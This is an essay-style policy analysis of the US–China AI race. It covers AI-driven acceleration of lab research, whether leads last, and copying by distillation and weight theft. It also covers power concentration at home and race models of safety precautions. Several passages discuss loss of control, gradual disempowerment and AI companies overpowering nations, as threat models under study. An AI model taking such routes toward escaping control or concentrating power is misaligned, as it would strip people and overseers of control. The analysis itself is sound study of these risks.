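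The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other labs. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep the pace from rising further.

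These findings led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. The group published AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on compute. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast.

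All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earlier date comes from keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, and the later one from extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helps them.

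Those dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company. The group's forecasting record also gives some reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that figure to 75%. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

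OpenAI's figures show both rapid improvement and large gaps. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but had a 75% failure rate on inference coding (writing the software that runs finished models). People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

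The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data refute the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) notes that benchmark results imply the best models of September 2026 could handle tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. At the same reliability, OpenAI's own central estimate for real work inside the company is only about 12 minutes, and Google's is about 9. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Naam blames the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

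But 80% is a demanding standard. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if its mistakes are easy to spot, so Naam's figures are compatible with METR's. Naam's figures are stronger evidence against the forecast that AI will soon replace the researchers. Naam had little data from Anthropic, though, which may be further along than the other two.

Google has given differing accounts of how much its AI speeds up its own AI research. In October, Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. That same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on a loop of recursive self-improvement, according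 to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发*, 2026). On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models released in five weeks, but adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

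Both accounts could be true. AI can do much of a lab's work without raising its overall pace if compute or human decisions limit that pace. The pace may also have picked up after October. For the period it covers, the safety report is better evidence than what executives say around a product launch, because Google tried to measure the overall pace.

AI is therefore speeding up research in at least one leading lab. A feedback loop that keeps accelerating with little human help is still a forecast, but serious people now expect one within a year or so.

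### Does faster research widen the gap?

Whether a lead lasts depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the leader takes six months to double the efficiency of its AI, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Fifteen doublings then take about 29 months. A rival on the same path seven months behind will just be finishing its sixth doubling, so the leader's AI will be about 500 times as efficient. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the leader will be less than one doubling ahead after 29 months.

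The lead is seven months in both cases. In the first, most of the progress happens in those months, and this is the case people have in mind when they say a short lead could be decisive. But even then, the rival catches up seven months later if the leader has meanwhile hit a limit, such as a shortage of chips, so the leader has only a short time to use its enormous superiority.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) think the second case is more likely. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit AI. They think competitors would soon catch up once the competitors' own systems entered the cycle of self-improvement. METR did not find strongly diminishing returns, which is evidence against their argument for the near future but little evidence about what happens after another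 ten doublings.

A larger weakness in Arbel and Tokson's argument is that the follower may not be on the same path. With a tenth of an American lab's compute, a Chinese lab could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, so a seven-month lag could grow to a year or more. This is the best reason to expect a lead to widen in months as well as in capability. Whether it does depends at least as much on America's advantage in chips as on how fast American labs train their next models.

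### Turning capability into power

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether there is a threshold at which AI gives its owner mastery over everyone with less capable AI, as many advocates of racing seem to imagine. It describes AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Level 30 might give a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it would over a rival at level 29. If no single step is decisive, reaching AGI first doesn't secure a lasting advantage, and a country would have to get far ahead and stay there. The paper leaves open whether any country could do this, since AI that discovers much more efficient algorithms might produce such a lead.

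A rival's nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominance, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after absorbing a first strike is very difficult to dominate, however poor its other technology. Aschenbrenner argued that advanced AI could overcome this obstacle by finding submarines and sabotaging weapons before anyone fired them. Rendall and colleagues cite other writers who make similar claims and think AI might also locate mobile missile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. By contrast, they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in a 2025 chapter for RAND that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

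Simple arithmetic supports Fearon's view. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 300 is about 5% (0.99^300). On average three survive, and each might destroy a city. The defender can improve its odds with old technology, by building more launchers, moving them more often or surrounding them with decoys. It can start before the attacker's AI is ready, and it may have its own AI to help.

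The assumption that each launcher survives or fails independently may be wrong, because an attack on the command system could disable all of them at once. A cyberattack might therefore be more dangerous than better sensors. Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt this way.

Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would find a way to overcome deterrence that no human has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to anyone who is certain that deterrence would survive. The uncertainty is just as much of a problem for a government that wants to base its strategy on disarming China, because it would be accepting the dangers of a race now for a weapon that no one can yet describe. Even once the weapon existed, the government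 would have to be confident enough that it would work to risk losing its own cities.

Turning a good design into a working arsenal also takes time. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. The United States chose the builder of the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. A government in a hurry can move much faster, but the Manhattan Project still took about three years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build a million of them. Robots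 might eventually speed up production too, though progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

Software is the exception, because a new cyber weapon needs no factory and a government could use it within days. If a lead of a few months is ever decisive, it will probably be through cyberattacks or something else that spreads as fast as code.

Economic superiority would take longer to build. Suppose advanced AI raises a country's growth from 3% to 30% a year, far above anything in history, and its rival gets the same AI seven months later. The leader's economy would end up about 15% larger relative to its rival's than before. That gain is valuable, and it lasts if both economies then grow at the same rate, but it is far from domination. The leading AI company would not necessarily keep the world market either. Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that protected earlier technology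 firms, and note that customers readily switch between models and care about cost and reliability as well as intelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even if the AI obeys the winner, someone else might get hold of it and misuse it, or people might gradually hand over so much work and authority that they lose control anyway. A state that wants to avoid these outcomes can't deploy its new AI everywhere at once, so it might not be able to use its advantage before its lead runs out.

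### How do followers copy a leader?

The simplest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. The leading labs have since become more secretive, but competitors can still learn a good deal from their products. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, which Arbel and Tokson consider the most important thing to know. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

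Distillation is a more direct way to copy. The follower asks the leader's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It doesn't need the leader's code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. But the follower still needs a capable model of its own to train, and it can only learn from models it can access, so a lab can protect its best model by keeping it inside the company.

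Keeping a model inside the company doesn't protect it from theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on any suitable chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, and a company at the highest can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025, and the companies couldn't have reached level 4 or 5 within a few months. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the weights too.

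Suppose an American lab finishes a powerful model in January, and a Chinese lab working alone would match it in August. The American lead would be seven months. But if Chinese spies steal the model and their engineers get it running in April, the lead lasts only three months. In general, if L is the lead without copying and c is the time from the model's completion until a rival has copied it and put it to use, the effective lead is the smaller of the two, or min(L, c).

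If the American lab races and finishes in November instead, its lead without copying would be nine months. If the spies still need three months, they get the model in February and the effective lead is still three months. Racing has brought the model to both countries two months sooner. If the lab had instead spent the money on security, and the theft had taken six months, it would have doubled its effective lead without training faster.

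Arbel and Tokson claim that the faster America develops advanced AI, "the sooner China will develop comparable systems". They are right if the follower's progress depends on copying the leader. But if the follower can't copy, or would take longer to copy than to do the work independently, each month the leader gains lengthens its lead.

The example simplifies in two ways that have opposite effects on the lead. If the spies steal the newest model in April instead of the January one, the American lead in models falls to zero that day. But the theft wouldn't give China any chips. China couldn't run as many copies of the model as the American lab, so the gap would start to open again unless the spies kept stealing newer models. Sabotage could also cut a lead short.

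Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. These technologies depend on huge investments, specialised factories and skills that people can't easily write down, so a rival can't catch up just by stealing a blueprint. AI models are much easier to copy than the chips they run on. America's most durable advantage is therefore probably in hardware, and the country would keep much of that advantage even if its labs trained new models more slowly.

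### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is one clear case of a country getting a revolutionary weapon well before its main rival. The United States tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not do so until August 1949. For four years, America alone had the most destructive weapon yet made and had shown in Japan that it would use it.

Its nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less power over the Soviet Union than one might expect. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. One reason was that the United States built bombs slowly and had only about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. Another was that using them against a recent ally would have horrified much of the American public. A few dozen bombs also might not have stopped the Red Army from overrunning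 Western Europe.

The Soviet Union also caught up by methods familiar to today's AI developers. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work. Days later the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how its scientists had built it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had already passed far more detailed information to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949. A month earlier, the CIA had still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test.

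America's four-year nuclear monopoly didn't bring dominance, but that doesn't mean a seven-month lead in AI must be useless. An atomic bomb could not help to design a better one, whereas AI might help to design better AI, so a lead in AI might grow in a way that America's nuclear lead did not. American leaders also chose restraint. A more ruthless government, or one with hundreds of bombs by 1947, might have gained much more from the same four years, and someone who fears a Chinese victory can reasonably say that Beijing might be less restrained.

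Other differences make a lasting AI advantage less likely. Soviet engineers who had the bomb's design still needed years to mine uranium and build reactors, while anyone with enough chips could run a stolen AI model almost immediately. The Soviet Union also had no nuclear weapons in 1945 to deter an attack. China already has hundreds, and an American government that reached superintelligence first would have to overcome that deterrent.

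## Would winning protect freedom and prosperity at home?

If the United States gets powerful AI first and keeps its lead, the AI that makes the country stronger than China would also make whoever controls it stronger than other Americans. Advocates of racing usually count a lasting US lead as a victory for free societies, but what the public gains depends on who controls the AI and what limits they face.

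### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who carry out orders, and workers who fund the state. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet government ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

AI could remove this kind of resistance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. Aschenbrenner had the same fear about a dictator, but Amodei applies it to any government, including his own.

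*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower change, in which AI systems take over much of a state's administration. A citizen can question a human official, but the paper notes that an AI's decision might be too complex for a person to review without using more AI. People would still vote, but their votes would have less and less influence over what the government did.

Governments depend on taxes from workers, which gives them one reason to keep citizens content. They would lose that reason if AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, compares this situation with states that live on oil. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Those monarchies share much of their oil money but give citizens little say in how they are governed. Norway also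 has a lot of oil but is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived. The comparison therefore gives some support to the paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, while governments still need their citizens.

This could happen without a coup. In an article by Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved at human speed will keep working when leaders have vast AI workforces. AI could also help citizens. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that voters could use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their past statements. That would help as long as politicians have to win votes, but it would do much less to restrain a leader who no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

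### What a race adds

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh argues that a government-backed race would concentrate power because leaders could more easily claim that they needed exclusive access to the best models and that transparency would slow the country down. Marsh thinks a race between barely supervised private labs would be even worse.

The Manhattan Project shows how far wartime secrecy can go. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating military spending, began asking about a huge secret plant in Washington State, which was being built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. The Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, after becoming president.

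Emergency powers could concentrate control further. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can already make companies put government orders first. Marsh mentions a law letting the federal government consolidate compute to increase the American lead, but is wary of such measures. If one project had most of the country's compute, Congress and the courts would have nobody with comparable AI to ask for a second opinion.

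At present the leading companies are a check on each other. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. Cotra also expects people and governments to rely increasingly on AI for protection against other AI, which would be risky if recursive self-improvement let one company pull far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company could use even a temporary lead to file patents on an unprecedented scale or to shape regulation in its own favour.

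A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether an AI company can refuse its government. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

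Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had acted illegally out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, but the court left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected, according to Guariglia's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that companies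 could otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so perhaps the law alone should limit what the military does with AI. But the law has large gaps. Amodei points out that American agencies can legally buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. "All lawful purposes" could therefore include a lot of surveillance. And OpenAI's quick deal suggests that one company's refusal may achieve little if a competitor is ready to replace it.

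### Would a Chinese victory be worse?

Advocates of racing can accept all of this and reply that a dictatorship with the same tools would be worse. Amodei, who makes this argument in detail, imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with ten million each on tasks such as military strategy, making drones and weapons research. A country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

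Amodei thinks a government could use AI to infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from widely available information. It could then find its opponents before they organised, and send autonomous weapons against them instead of soldiers, who might change sides. Elections, mutinies and uprisings have ended many bad governments, but a government with these tools might never fall. He therefore wants the most powerful countries to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against AI-driven repression.

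China has fewer protections to begin with. The Communist Party controls the army and the courts, and in 2018 the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms. Anthropic could criticise the US government in public, take it to court and win one of two cases. A Chinese company in a similar dispute with the army would have very little chance of doing the same, so the same AI would probably be more dangerous if the Chinese government controlled it than if the US government did.

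An American victory might not prevent the harms on Amodei's list. Mass surveillance doesn't require the world's best AI, so even if China's models stay seven months behind, the Chinese government can still use them to watch its own people, and perhaps to stay in power indefinitely. An American lead would protect those people only if the United States used it to force political change in China. Racing does more to protect people outside China, including Americans, from Chinese domination, but that is a danger only if AI can give China a decisive strategic advantage.

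*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Racing is meant to prevent the first but could make the second more likely. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. These figures are mostly gut estimates.

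Suppose America has a 70% chance of developing advanced AI before China without racing and an 80% chance if it races. Suppose also that a Chinese victory always leads to a lasting autocracy, while an American victory does so 10% of the time. Without a race, the total chance of autocracy is 37% (30% from a Chinese victory and 7% from an American one). If racing leaves American institutions as strong as before, the total falls to 28%. But if secrecy and emergency powers raise the chance of autocracy after an American victory from 10% to 25%, the total rises to 40%, which is higher than without a race. The two policies carry equal risk when that chance is about 21%.

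These figures are invented, and they leave out loss of control. They also rest on the assumption that a Chinese victory always ends freedom, which favours racing. Even so, a moderate weakening of American institutions cancels the benefit of being ten percentage points more likely to win.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that the race itself is undemocratic. Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but Lovely replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that nobody voted to build machines that replace people. Lovely overstates the objection, since Americans elected the officials who now favour racing. Still, voters have never had a clear choice on whether to build AGI.

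### Who would get the money?

Amodei expects powerful AI to bring very fast growth and possibly lasting job losses, which would keep the economy in a state of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". A country can become richer while most of its people become poorer. Suppose workers earn 60% of national income. If AI doubles that income but cuts the workers' share to 20%, their total earnings fall by a third. The owners of AI companies, chips and land get the rest unless the government taxes and redistributes it.

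Nothing on that scale has happened yet. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something other than AI explains at least part of the decline. All three results are compatible with AI reducing junior jobs before it affects anyone else.

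If the losses spread, more people will probably want to slow AI down. Amodei already sees hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. He proposes wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. Policies like these could keep a race politically possible, since people who share the gains have less reason to stop it. Cures for common diseases would also make the public less willing to accept a delay.

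A pause might disappoint people who support it because they fear losing their jobs to AI. It would stop companies from developing more capable models, but employers could keep replacing workers with existing ones. Support for a pause could then fade even if the pause was reducing the risk of catastrophe. Job losses could also increase support for racing if politicians managed to blame them on Chinese competition.

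### How companies use China

American technology companies have cited competition with China to oppose regulation since well before ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected examples from 2018 to 2022, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives later ones.

| Date | Who | What they opposed | Their argument |
|---|---|---|---|
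| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Limits on facial recognition | America would fall behind Chinese competitors |
| 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook | Breaking up technology companies | Chinese companies would stay whole |
| 2021 | CCIA, a technology lobby group | Competition bills in Congress | Foreign companies would gain an advantage |
| 2022 | US Chamber of Commerce | A federal privacy bill | America was in a global race with China |
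| 2024 | A website backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests | The bill would let China take the lead |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, with money from Meta | Differing state AI laws | China could surge ahead |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Copyright limits on training data | America had to beat China |

Companies have also used the argument to ask for money. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI. He told American intelligence officials that the company had to match an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they believed would help China gain AI superiority.

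By September 2026, President Trump was making the argument himself. When asked whether he would support slowing AI development, he cited China and said that "whoever wins AI wins", The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reported.

An argument can serve someone's interests and still be sound. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere. The critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder, for example, is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Companies' motives also differ. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by The News International, thinks Amodei worries about authoritarian control of AI, while Altman and Zuckerberg see the race mainly as an economic one. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's, but he also favours tighter chip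 controls on China, which would handicap some of Anthropic's competitors.

The companies' interests are a reason to check their claims, and some of the claims are wrong. Several depended on China leaving its technology companies alone, but the AI Now Institute notes that China was toughening competition enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and adding data-protection rules. The claim about SB 1047 also seems exaggerated. Delaying a release by six weeks for a safety test would equal about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and the lab could keep developing its next model in the meantime. A rule would have to slow development itself, and by much more than six weeks, to give China the lead.

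Companies that want America to beat China still disagree about which policy would achieve that. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips widely, while Anthropic says America wins by keeping them from China. At least one of these positions is wrong, and each benefits the company that holds it.

### What would have to be true for the public to win?

The people who control powerful AI would have to remain answerable to everyone else. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps with an off switch held by a judge or legal panel. He also proposes that the government ban the use of these weapons inside the country. He would close the legal gap that allows bulk analysis of purchased data. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

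Congress would need to know what the government and the labs were building. Marsh recommends a small joint committee that could see classified material and summon company leaders. Marsh considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and thinks much of the danger comes from lab leaders acting in secret, so the committee would also need access to unreleased models. The companies' own promises would not be enough. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the "morally binding" commitment their executives signed at the White House in September 2026 gives no public authority the power to punish a breach.

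Prosperity needs a similar guarantee. Taxes and income support would have to be in law before companies could do without most workers, because after that, strikes and lost tax revenue would put little pressure on companies or the government.

These safeguards would also have to work quickly. Judge Lin's ruling came about six months after the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If America's lead is seven months and its government misuses AI on the first day, a court order to stop could come with only about a month of the lead left.

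## Does competition make developers take fewer precautions?

An American victory protects nobody if the winner can't control its AI. Competition could make loss of control more likely, because a developer that stops to test a model loses time to one that doesn't. In theory this effect can be very large, but direct evidence from real companies is more limited, and most of it concerns American firms competing with each other.

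### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

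A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both start with total safety (s = 1). If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 because a loss is worth nothing and a win is worth 1. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore comes out ahead by cutting. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until s = 0.5. At that point a win is worth only half as much, so the gain from another cut no longer exceeds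 the loss. Whichever team wins then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

A team that kept total safety while its rival cut to 0.5 would win only one race in eight, so the winner is usually a team that cut safety. But when both teams cut safety equally, competition raises the risk and the more capable team still wins, as it would have if neither had.

With n teams, the safety level in this case is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A high µ means more, because teams then tend to differ so much in capability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins. The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

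| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, is high enough. In that case, more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take fewer precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

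When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead lets a developer be cautious. It also means that the danger is greatest when rivals are nearly level and know it.

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If d is 0.1, the stronger state wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the time when m is 50. When m is low, the outcome depends mostly on luck and cutting corners achieves little, so states are more careful.

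The role of luck also affects whether the race is safer when rivals can see each other's progress. Two states that can do so may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6, where luck matters less. Luck may matter fairly little in AI, since developers can predict much of what extra compute will bring. In that case, public rankings that show labs almost level could make them less careful.

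Their historical cases differ on whether better information about a rival calms a race. It might have done so in two of them. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was behind in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about theirs, and it built them in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases mostly show how hard states competed, not how carefully they built.

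Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each state then takes even fewer precautions, because it bears the whole delay they cause but gets only part of the benefit. This seems closer to AI, where the lab in second place also runs powerful models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, examines when a state that is behind will use a technology before learning to make it safe. As Emery-Xu and colleagues describe its results, a larger lead lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

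All these models assume that safety precautions slow developers down. Some precautions don't, because customers also want AI that follows instructions. A developer might also take a risk without knowing it, in which case pressure from rivals explains little of its risk-taking.

### What do expert surveys show?

Many AI researchers think a disaster is possible. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Most of them answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

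| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered each question, but the wording probably matters too. Respondents to the same survey gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending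 on how the researchers asked.

Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and the results can vary greatly depending on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a nearly identical question, and their average estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are presumably more worried than most. AI researchers aren't an ideal sample either, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

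In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking each to rate the risks in their own field. The survey covered racing as "competitive dynamics", which tied with two other risks for the highest severity out of 24. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 7% if they took practical, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it could fall far short of extinction. The description the experts read already said that competition increases the risk of unsafe releases, so their answers show how much harm they expect from racing but can't confirm that it makes developers careless.

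Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't settle what to do about it. When Grace and colleagues asked which global rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Surveys like these are good evidence that people in the field take catastrophe seriously, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is.

### The Hugging Face incident

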